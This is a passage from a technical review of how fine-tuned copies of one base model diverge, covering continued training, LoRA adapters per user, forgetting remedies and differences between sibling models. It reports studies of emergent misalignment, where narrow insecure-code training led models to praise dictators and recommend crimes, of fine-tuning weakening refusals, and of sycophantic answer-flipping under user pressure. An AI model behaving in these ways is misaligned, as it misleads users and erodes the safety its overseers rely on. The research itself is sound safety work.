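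Not every kind of extra training text had this effect. The second web branch and the mathematics branch gained no protection, and the branch trained on norms gained almost none, although its text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection. The order of training also mattered: when a copy was trained on both safety text and filtered web text, its refusal on AdvBench, another of the three sets, fell by 2.6 points if the safety text came last and by 12.7 points if it came first.

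Despite its advantage, the safety branch refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A classifier for harmful answers showed at most a weak difference between the branches, so the extra refusals did not clearly make the model's output safer.

Later forks differed much less. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety branch's advantage fell from 9.1 points for the fork at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 9.1 figure differs from the 8.2 points above because it includes test requests that overlap with the safety text. The result at 504 billion varied by 4.5 points between seeds, so it may not differ from zero. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the window relative to all earlier training, which fell from about 1 per cent at the first fork to 0.01 per cent at the last. Shrinking the window at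 the first fork to 5 million tokens also nearly removed the effect.

Customers' text could change the company's assistants even though it would be a tiny share of their training data. Ten million tokens of a lawyer's text would be 0.00025 per cent of a 4-trillion-token history. But the assistants would be trained on this text after their safety training, whereas the six branches were trained on theirs before it, and much smaller amounts of data can change a finished assistant.

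### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that teaching a language model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which they call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

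A leading explanation is that the model already contains representations of different kinds of speaker, or personas, and that narrow training strengthens a bad one. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, by giving the model identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The resulting differences in the model's internal activity lay largely along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subject areas.

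Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, and all the results come from one model.

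In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models, and steering them could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour.

This explanation suggests that forks trained on different harmful material could change in the same way. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on different narrow datasets shifted along nearly the same internal direction, and an argument that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data produced more misalignment when spread over four subjects than when limited to one. An assistant trained on bad medical advice and another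 trained on risky financial advice might then resemble each other on unrelated questions, and both would differ from the rest of the thousand.

The checkpoint also seems to affect which questions a model gives misaligned answers to after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterward. They also tried several learning schedules and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying clearly better aligned.

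Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and models trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, the opposite of the original contrast. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. With lengths equalised, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. If a disposition flips this easily, sibling models with similar histories could end up in different states, depending on what each learned last.

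### Loss of plasticity

A long sequence of training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its capacity to keep changing under further training. Lu and colleagues cite research on this loss by Dohare and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. A copy that has lost its plasticity stops learning from its customer, and so stops drifting away from the other copies. If some copies lose plasticity sooner than others, some assistants will keep adapting after others have stopped.

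Ordinary tests of current ability would not reveal whether a copy has become slower to learn. The company would have to train each copy and a fresh copy of the checkpoint on the same new material and compare how quickly they learn. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the two branches learned arithmetic equally well but lost their refusal behavior at different rates, so a copy can keep its ability to learn and still be less stable than another copy.

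### What replay, KL penalties and anchoring preserve and cost

Replay, the oldest of these three remedies, mixes old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that switches between an old and a new behaviour. With supervised training on new data alone, the best solution drops the old behaviour entirely. If a fraction of the training data is old, the best solution gives the old behaviour the same fraction of the probability. Reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour hardly disturbs it, provided the two behaviours are clearly distinct.

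Replay should also slow the divergence of siblings if they all replay the same examples. In the earlier example of two quadratic losses with minima 0.5 apart, suppose a fifth of each copy's training comes from shared old data with the same curvature. The final gap then shrinks by a fifth, to 0.4. Replay requires access to the old data, which may be private or unavailable, and in this example it uses a fifth of the training on things the copy already knows.

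Weight anchoring needs no old data, because it penalises movement away from the old weights. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds to the loss

(λ/2) · Σₖ Fₖ · (wₖ − wₖ*)²

where wₖ* is the old value of weight k, λ sets the strength, and Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the old outputs depend on that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.05 if Fₖ is 10 but only 0.0005 if Fₖ is 0.1. The penalty is an approximation of the curvature formula for forgetting. It ignores how weights interact, and computing Fₖ takes extra passes through the network.

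The simple distance penalty from the discussion of the kernel regime treats every weight as equally important. In *MERGETUNE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this penalty from the same curvature formula and add a term that keeps loss low along the line to the fine-tuned model. They tested the method on CLIP, averaging over 11 image datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the trained classes from 69.3 to 82.7 per cent but lowered it on new classes from 74.2 to 63.2. Continued training with both terms gave 80.8 and 74.0 per cent, recovering nearly all the lost accuracy on new classes while losing about 2 points on the trained classes. An older method that corresponds to the distance penalty alone gave 80.7 and 73.6, so most of the benefit probably comes from that penalty.

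A KL penalty restricts the model's outputs instead of its weights. Reinforcement learning often includes one, but it usually applies only to prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to measure, since forgetting happens on old tasks. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

B · √( (T/2) · K )

where B is the range of possible rewards, T is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, K = 0.0002 guarantees a drop of at most 0.1. At K = 0.02 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

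Measuring K requires old prompts, so Luo and colleagues propose a substitute that they call continual policy optimization. It identifies the weights that moved most while the model learned each earlier task, and penalises further movement of those weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the model with 4 billion weights:

| Training method | Right after learning each task | At the end of all five tasks |
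|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Continual policy optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 |

The ordinary KL penalty helped somewhat here, though unevenly across model sizes, and it consistently reduced learning. Protecting the most-moved weights preserved far more and barely reduced performance on the new tasks. When Luo and colleagues protected an equal number of random weights instead, final accuracy was only 56.2 per cent. The model with its most-moved weights protected also averaged 64.3 on 11 other benchmarks, compared with 59.5 for the original model and 50.9 for the GSPO model.

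A KL limit on every copy also limits how much the copies' outputs can differ from each other. If each copy's next-token distribution on some input has a KL divergence of at most 0.005 from the checkpoint's, a standard inequality implies that the probability of any token or set of tokens differs by at most 0.05 between a copy and the checkpoint, and by at most 0.10 between any two copies. This is true however many copies there are and whatever they have learned. But it applies only to inputs on which the limit holds, and small differences at each token can still add up to quite different texts. On tax law, where the lawyer needs the assistant to change, the company would have to relax the limit.

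## Small per-user adapters on a shared model

Instead of penalising changes to a model's weights, a company can freeze them and train a small adapter for each customer. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each weight matrix W that the engineers choose to adapt, LoRA adds the product of two smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the update. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts at zero, a new adapter has no effect, and every customer's copy begins identical to the base model.

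For example, if B is a column with entries 1 and 2 and A is the row (3, −1), their product has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Every row of a rank 1 update is a multiple of the same row, and at rank 16 every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each. Training therefore adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million that stay frozen.

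### Returning to the base model

Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, because training never changes the base weights W. Ordinary continued training overwrites the old weights, so restoring them requires a saved copy of the checkpoint. Adapters also save storage. One common configuration for a model with 7 billion weights trains 4.19 million numbers per user, or about 8 megabytes at two bytes each. A thousand users would need about 8 gigabytes of adapters and one 14-gigabyte base model, compared with 14,000 gigabytes for a thousand full copies.

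Engineers sometimes merge an adapter into W, such as before training a new one for the next task. They can then no longer recover the base by switching the adapter off, and subtracting the update can leave rounding errors. Removing an adapter also erases everything the copy has learned about its customer.

Switching an adapter on and off is useful for monitoring. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task, for each of three models with about a billion weights. After each task, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with the adapter on and off, using a fixed set of unrelated questions. Arithmetic training caused the largest KL divergence from the base in every model, and Gemma drifted more than Qwen or Llama. In some cases, this comparison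 revealed harmful changes that the task scores did not show.

### What rank limits

An adapter has few parameters, but it can still change the weights or the behaviour a great deal. Its rank restricts the form of the update but doesn't limit its size. For example, if a rank-1 adapter on the matrix above has α = 1 and all 8,192 of its trained parameters are set to 1, it adds 1 to each of the 16.8 million weights and moves the matrix an L2 distance of 4,096. The Alpaca run described earlier moved the whole of Qwen2.5-7B by only about 3.

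Low rank guarantees some shared behavior between two siblings. At r = 16, each adapter responds to at most 16 directions of a layer's input, so both copies of the layer produce the same output for any input that lies within a shared subspace of at least 4,064 of the 4,096 dimensions. But real inputs rarely lie entirely within that subspace, and the guarantee weakens as the group grows. The directions of 256 adapters can cover the whole input space, so low rank alone does not guarantee any shared behavior across a thousand assistants.

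How much behaviour changes depends on the strength of the update. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) scaled finished adapters, which leaves their rank unchanged, and measured perplexity on ordinary text. With a Llama adapter trained on mathematics, perplexity was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times the strength. With a Qwen adapter trained on instructions, it was 6.7, 6.8 and 7.8 at the same strengths.

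Even a tiny adapter can learn a substantial skill. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but fell behind once a dataset exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company explains that each attempt at a problem supplies only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters.

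### Whether adapters forget less

The idea that adapters protect old abilities comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and measured forgetting on general reasoning and science questions. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the model with all its weights trained solved 26.3 per cent of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5 per cent on the general questions. The model with a rank-256 adapter solved 22.4 per cent of the programming problems but scored 61.7 per cent on the general questions. In mathematics, training an adapter of this rank caused nearly as much forgetting as training all the weights.

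In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues looked in the weights for the cause of the forgetting. Any weight matrix breaks down into perpendicular directions (singular vectors), each with a strength (its singular value). Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. In a matrix with 4,096 original directions, a new direction can be an equal mix of them all and still resemble none of them, because its cosine similarity with each is only 1/64.

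These new directions caused much of the forgetting. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. The most worrying result for assistants that keep learning came when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, with the lowest-rank models doing worst.

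Xie and Alanwar worked out when an intruder appears. Each layer has a threshold θ, which they calculate from the original weights alone. If σ is the largest singular value of BA and γ is its scaling factor (α/r in standard LoRA), the critical strength is

s* = θ / (γσ)

For instance, with θ = 3 and γσ = 2, an intruder appears once the adapter is 1.5 times its normal strength. The formula was accurate to within a factor of two in 82 per cent of 9,840 tests on layers from 18 adapters. A constant chosen afterwards for each adapter was equally accurate by that measure but, unlike the formula, could not identify which layers were at risk.

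At normal strength, rank-256 adapters produced intruders in none of OLMo-2's layers but in 91 per cent of Mistral's. Among updates of equal size, those in layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those in layers below it. Keeping updates within limits based on the thresholds reduced forgetting by 62 per cent in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task. A company could therefore check its base model's thresholds before training any adapters.

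Full fine-tuning may have looked worse than LoRA in Biderman and colleagues' 2024 study partly because of its learning rate. That study compared the methods at the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared runs at many learning rates and used the same optimiser as in pretraining. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They tested three kinds of training data on a small GPT-2 model but only mathematics on Llama-2-7B, and mathematics was the less favourable case for LoRA in the 2024 study.

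In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) got the opposite result from Shuttleworth and colleagues. BERT models trained on four tasks in sequence forgot 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA. However, the LoRA models ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5 against 64.5 per cent. Since they had forgotten almost nothing, they must have learned much less. Pandey used one learning rate for both methods, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning.

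Other recent work also finds that LoRA limits forgetting only under some conditions. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds in a simplified network that LoRA forgets less only if the network has not yet specialised in the old task. After that, LoRA reuses the specialised units and forgets as much as full training. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that forgetting in synthetic tests depended on the angle between the tasks' gradients and hardly changed between ranks 1 and 32. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), both LoRA and full fine-tuning badly damaged performance on unrelated tests when a model learned single facts. Using a low rank therefore doesn't remove the need to test old abilities, especially if a company merges successive adapters into the same weights.

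### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested private adapters in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, using a method they call One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User, or OPPU. They first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with data from other users, then gave each of the 100 most active users a private adapter. Average history length ranged from about 56 items per user for movie tagging to 960 for product ratings.

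The main alternative is retrieval, which finds relevant items in the user's history and adds them to the prompt. The table compares the methods, with four retrieved items per request. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Task (measure) | No personalisation | Retrieval | Private adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
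| Movie tags (accuracy) | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Rewriting tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The adapters usually helped most when combined with retrieval. On five of the study's seven tasks, adapters alone did worse than retrieving four items from the user's history. They had an advantage when the history contained little that was directly relevant. With only the 100 least relevant items available, the adapters still chose 68.3 per cent of citations correctly, while accuracy with one retrieved item fell from 65.9 to 62.6 per cent.

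Adapter capacity was probably not the limit. The product-rating histories averaged about 200,000 tokens per user, so an adapter with 4.19 million parameters would have about 20 parameters per token. The greater risk is that a copy overfits its few examples.

A later comparison on Qwen2.5-7B was less favourable to private training. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the base model's average classification accuracy was 50.5 per cent. Private adapters raised it to 56.8 per cent, and including the user's full history in the prompt raised it to 57.5 per cent. On one writing task, private adapters lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.283 to 0.208.

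Their own method trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce an adapter directly from a description of the user and some past items. It reached 58.0 per cent without training on the individual user. It would also remove one source of divergence between siblings, the SGD noise that separate training runs would add. The hypernetwork gives the same adapter for the same input, so two users with identical profiles and requests would get identical models.

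These studies train each adapter once. In *SPRInG*, which is closer to the case of the thousand assistants, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the histories of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers into five periods and updated each user's adapter as new periods arrived. The users themselves changed over time. The researchers' abstracts shifted in meaning about seven times as much between the first and last periods as between random parts of one user's history.

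Kim and Kim updated each adapter only on items that it did not yet predict well, and kept the hardest items for retrieval. In review writing, this gave ROUGE-L scores (a related measure that takes word order into account) about 16 per cent higher than those of the best competing continual-learning method. Selective updating was also 8 per cent better than updating on everything. These scores measure how well each copy matched its own user, but they don't measure how far the copies diverged from one another.

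### How different users' adapters are

Tan, Zeng and colleagues compared the adapters of 100 users with one another and found cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, so the adapters pointed in partly similar directions but were far from identical. If two updates have equal length and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2(1 − c)) times that length. For similarities in this range, two users' adapters would be 0.8 to 1.1 times as far from each other as each is from the shared model with no adapter.

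This similarity is hard to interpret because different pairs of A and B can give the same update, due to the same rescaling symmetry that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have. If all the adapters started from the same random A, that would also raise their similarity.

In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by comparing the products. They took 32 output directions, 0.8 per cent of the total, from one group of users' updates and measured how much of other users' updates lay along them. These directions accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the squared size of the other users' updates. Directions from random groupings accounted for only 14 to 21 percentage points less, so some of the overlap does not come from real users' habits.

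Sui and colleagues then built a system that shares nearly everything among users. It has a bank of 32 small updates and selects four of them based on the user's history and current request. It trains only eight values per user, which control a further correction. The system did better than private adapters on all six tasks tested, with 64.5 per cent accuracy on movie tags against 61.9. Without the eight values and their correction, accuracy was still 63.4 per cent, so most of the personalisation came from choosing among the shared updates.

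*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design. All users share A and B, and each user has a short list of numbers that adjusts the strength of each component. A company could test the shared components before release, but it would still need to test combinations of them and limit their strength, because even a few personal numbers can have large effects.

All this evidence comes from narrow tasks. One hundred people who tag movies have more in common with each other than a tax lawyer has with a school, so the company's adapters might overlap much less.

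### General ability and safety

The per-user results above measure success at tasks such as tagging and writing headlines, so they provide little evidence about whether the copies would still refuse harmful requests. Training an adapter can change the model's refusals even when W is frozen, because they depend on the combined weights W + (α/r)BA.

Research on fine-tuning in general suggests that per-user adapters could make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral became easier to provoke into harmful answers after training on harmless mathematics, film-review or programming data, and more so when the data included harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful responses after training on ordinary instructions. Neither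 paper covers training on individual users' histories, so the size of the effect in personal adapters is unknown.

Training an adapter can also weaken the model's general abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial loss with plain LoRA and recovered about 4 percentage points with a form of weight anchoring. Stronger anchoring, however, reduced or slowed learning.

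### Trained weights or stored text

Running a thousand adapters on one model is practical. Thinking Machines says a single server can hold many adapters in memory and process requests for them together, which the serving programs vLLM and SGLang support. Training them is harder, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues describe updating private adapters in real time as computationally prohibitive in systems with millions of users.

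The research does not establish whether any large deployed assistant in late 2026 trained separate weights for each user, or whether all of them personalised only through stored text. This matters because an assistant that only stores text about its users has not forked. Every user has the same weights, and deleting the text restores the original behaviour. Users can still get different answers because their prompts contain different text, but those differences do not build up in the network.

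In the Qwen comparison, putting the full history in the prompt reduced accuracy little or not at all relative to private adapters, but requests took 462 milliseconds on average instead of 36.

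## How released models with a common base differ in behaviour

Developers have forked several openly released models. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is the base of Meta's chat version, Tülu-3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Hermes-3 from Nous Research. These three models went through full post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so they have had much more separate training than the copies in most experiments. But nobody designed them as an experiment, and they differ in more than their training data.

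### Distance in weights and difference in behaviour

Comparing the weights of models with a common base is an unreliable way to find out how differently they behave. Kwok and colleagues found little or no relation between weight distance and loss barriers in fine-tuned language models. Models whose weights are close together can behave differently, and models whose weights are far apart can behave alike, because the effect of a change in the weights depends on its direction as well as its size.

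Models with distant weights can behave in nearly the same way. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 15 LoRA adapters for a model that predicts brain activity, changing only the random seed. The updates from two seeds were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The updates point in different directions because LoRA starts from a random matrix A, which changes little during training and restricts the directions the update can take.

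Random seeds can separate adapters more than training data does. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) compared adapters for an image model that detects flaws in tissue slides. The distance between adapters, relative to the size of their updates, was 1.08 to 1.10 when they had the same data and different seeds, but 0.21 to 0.39 when they had different data and the same seed. Yet the adapters with the same data behaved almost identically, with false-positive rates of 1.6 and 1.2 per cent on clean slides in one case. If a company started each customer's adapter from a different random seed, the distances between the adapters would probably reveal little about how their training data differed.

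Someone who wants to disguise a copied model can also make its weights look different. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists six ways to reorder or rotate a language model's weights without changing its outputs. In a test in *SELF* (2025), reordering a model's hidden units changed some of its weights substantially but changed its logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) by only about 0.00008.

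Models with nearby weights can also behave very differently. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 10,000 of the roughly 20 million numbers in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they chose the 10,000 at random, the model solved 9.8 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 9.5 per cent before training. When they chose the 10,000 with the largest average gradients, it solved 64.2 per cent, slightly more than when they trained the whole adapter.

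The chosen numbers moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones. But in related runs with a similar total change, the random ones still barely changed the model's predictions. Under supervised fine-tuning, random choices usually worked nearly as well as careful ones, so the importance of direction also depends on the kind of training.

### Equal scores and different answers

Average scores can hide differences between siblings, because the questions that only one model gets right offset those that only the other gets right. Two siblings that each get 80 of 100 questions right may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40 of them.

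*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured how often such differences cancel out in compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits. Compressed copies have had no further training, so they are only indirect evidence about forks. Across 1,707 comparisons on individual tasks, the typical share of questions that only one model got right was about five times the typical difference in score. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In an extreme case, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 and 73.7 per cent on GSM8K, but on 17.7 per cent of the problems one was right and the other wrong.

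Updates to released models also produce gains and losses that cancel out. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found reliable changes on 21 per cent of questions after a minor Llama update and on 28 per cent after a new generation of Qwen. These changes usually included both gains and losses. A model's answer can also vary when a user repeats a question, so researchers need repeated samples to recognise a real change. Asking each question once missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of commercial models, used 50 trials per question.

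Singh also calculates how many questions a company would need to show that two models' average scores are within a margin m of each other:

n = (2.487 / m)² · p

Here p is the share of questions that only one model gets right. The constant assumes a 5 per cent error rate and an 80 per cent chance of success if the true averages are equal. At the median p of 12 per cent, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,850 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. The company would have to test each of its thousand assistants this thoroughly, and two that passed could still differ on 12 per cent of the questions.

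### How much a model yields and on which questions

The most detailed study of item-level differences between released models with a common base is *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026). It covers sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence. The study followed 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages, each a training path from early pretraining or a base model to a released model.

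Each trial begins with a short first-person account of something the narrator did, and asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answers. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the verdict without naming an alternative ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers record the probability of each option. They used 240 moral accounts and, at selected checkpoints, 240 factual claims.

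A flip is a second verdict that contradicts the planted one. The amount of yielding to an opposing opinion is

S = (flip rate after the opposing opinion) − (flip rate after the neutral remark)

Subtracting the flips that follow a neutral remark matters because models abandon planted verdicts even without pressure. One pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B did so 46 per cent of the time.

Most lineages already yielded before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after instructions were added to the pretraining data. In Apertus v1 8B, S stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training raised S in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11.

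Two models can have the same S but yield on different questions, so Huang and Cai also recorded an item map, which lists how strongly the pressure affected each of the 240 items. In one item, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's flip probability on this item from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised the Meta chat version's only from 0.49 to 0.60.

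To find out where a released model's item map comes from, they tried to predict it from the model's earlier checkpoints and from its siblings. Two models might look alike only because the same items flip in both without any pressure. The researchers therefore first predicted the map from the other model's answers without pressure, which left a squared error E₀. They then added that model's own item map, which reduced the error to E₁, and calculated

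I = 1 − E₁ / E₀

on items that they had not used to fit the prediction. For Tülu-3 8B, its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, and the best sibling, Meta's chat version, removed 19 per cent. The table shows the percentage removed for opposing opinions on the moral accounts:

| Released model | Base model | Own checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | Own checkpoint after preference training | Best sibling |
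|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 8B | 3 | 44 | 85 | 19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −1 | 69 | 98 | 44 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 15 | 46 | 92 | 11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 9 | 92 | 93 | 14 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 4 | 41 | 93 | 17 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 14 | 90 | 94 | 21 |

A negative value means that adding the item map made the prediction slightly worse. The base models predicted very little of these item maps, so the maps formed mainly during post-training. On the factual claims, the OLMo-3 7B siblings predicted more of each other's maps, up to 44 per cent, but each model's own checkpoints still predicted its map far better.

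Each OLMo-3 Instruct model started from the checkpoint saved after its Think sibling's supervised fine-tuning, so the two share more than a base model. That checkpoint already predicted most of the final Think model's vulnerability map, but the finished Think and Instruct models predicted little of each other's. Models that split late in training therefore may not keep the same vulnerabilities.

These figures cover only the part of the map that the answers given without pressure don't explain. Within each released model, those answers explained a median of 71 per cent of the variation in the pressure effect on moral accounts, so two siblings could be more alike in overall vulnerability than a figure like 19 per cent suggests.

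The siblings in the table differed in training recipe as well as data stream. Huang and Cai also include a closer parallel to the thousand assistants: five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, code, following instructions, general tasks or a mixture. On a broader measure with 13 kinds of pressure, the best sibling removed 67 to 91 per cent of the error for these five models, compared with 10 per cent for Instruct and 8 per cent for Think. The range for the five fell to 29 to 70 per cent when the researchers used the models' own chat format.

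Models trained on different tasks can therefore have similar item maps. But the base alone removed 33 to 94 per cent of the error for the five models, so some of them may have stayed alike because their training changed this behaviour little. None of the five had supervised fine-tuning, so their similarity may not extend to assistants trained on written examples.

Huang and Cai listed the 48 items on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most under pressure. A list of the same length from the model's own checkpoint after preference training contained 90 per cent of those items, and a sibling model's list contained 50 per cent. A random list would contain 20 per cent. If the company's assistants differed as much as these siblings, the weak points found by testing only some of them would be a poor guide to those of the rest.

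The study compares training paths that were each run once, so it can't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that refusal patterns correlate at 0.984 between copies of one base model post-trained the same way, and at 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds. The correlation between reruns of the same pretraining seed was only slightly above 0.811.

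### Where in the network siblings differ

Models with a common base may compute the same answer differently. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by cutting a base model and its descendants at the same depth, so that either model's late layers could take input from either model's early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cut was at layer 19 of 32.

The base and the descendant continue the same prompt until their most likely next tokens differ. At that point, Y is the logit of the descendant's token minus the logit of the base's token. Replacing the base's late layers with the descendant's changes Y by

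Δ_B = Y(base early, descendant late) − Y(base early, base late)

when the early layers come from the base, and by

Δ_D = Y(descendant early, descendant late) − Y(descendant early, base late)

when they come from the descendant. The difference between these effects,

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

measures how much the new late layers depend on the early layers that trained with them. Averaged over five pairs of base and chat models, Δ_B was 0.76 and Δ_D was 2.44, so C was 1.68. The late layers still had some effect after the base's early layers, but it was only about a third as large.

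Zhou applied the method to seven released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts:

| Descendant | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu-3 after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta's chat version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tülu-3 after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tülu-3, final version | +2.20 |

The three Tülu-3 checkpoints are successive stages of one model, so the table contains only five separate siblings. OpenMath2, which specialises in mathematics, is the most distinctive. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised Y by 3.43 when they followed the base's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. The late layers had clearly learned something substantial, but its effect did not depend on changes in the early layers. In Tülu-3, by contrast, much of the effect depended on early and late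 layers that had trained together.

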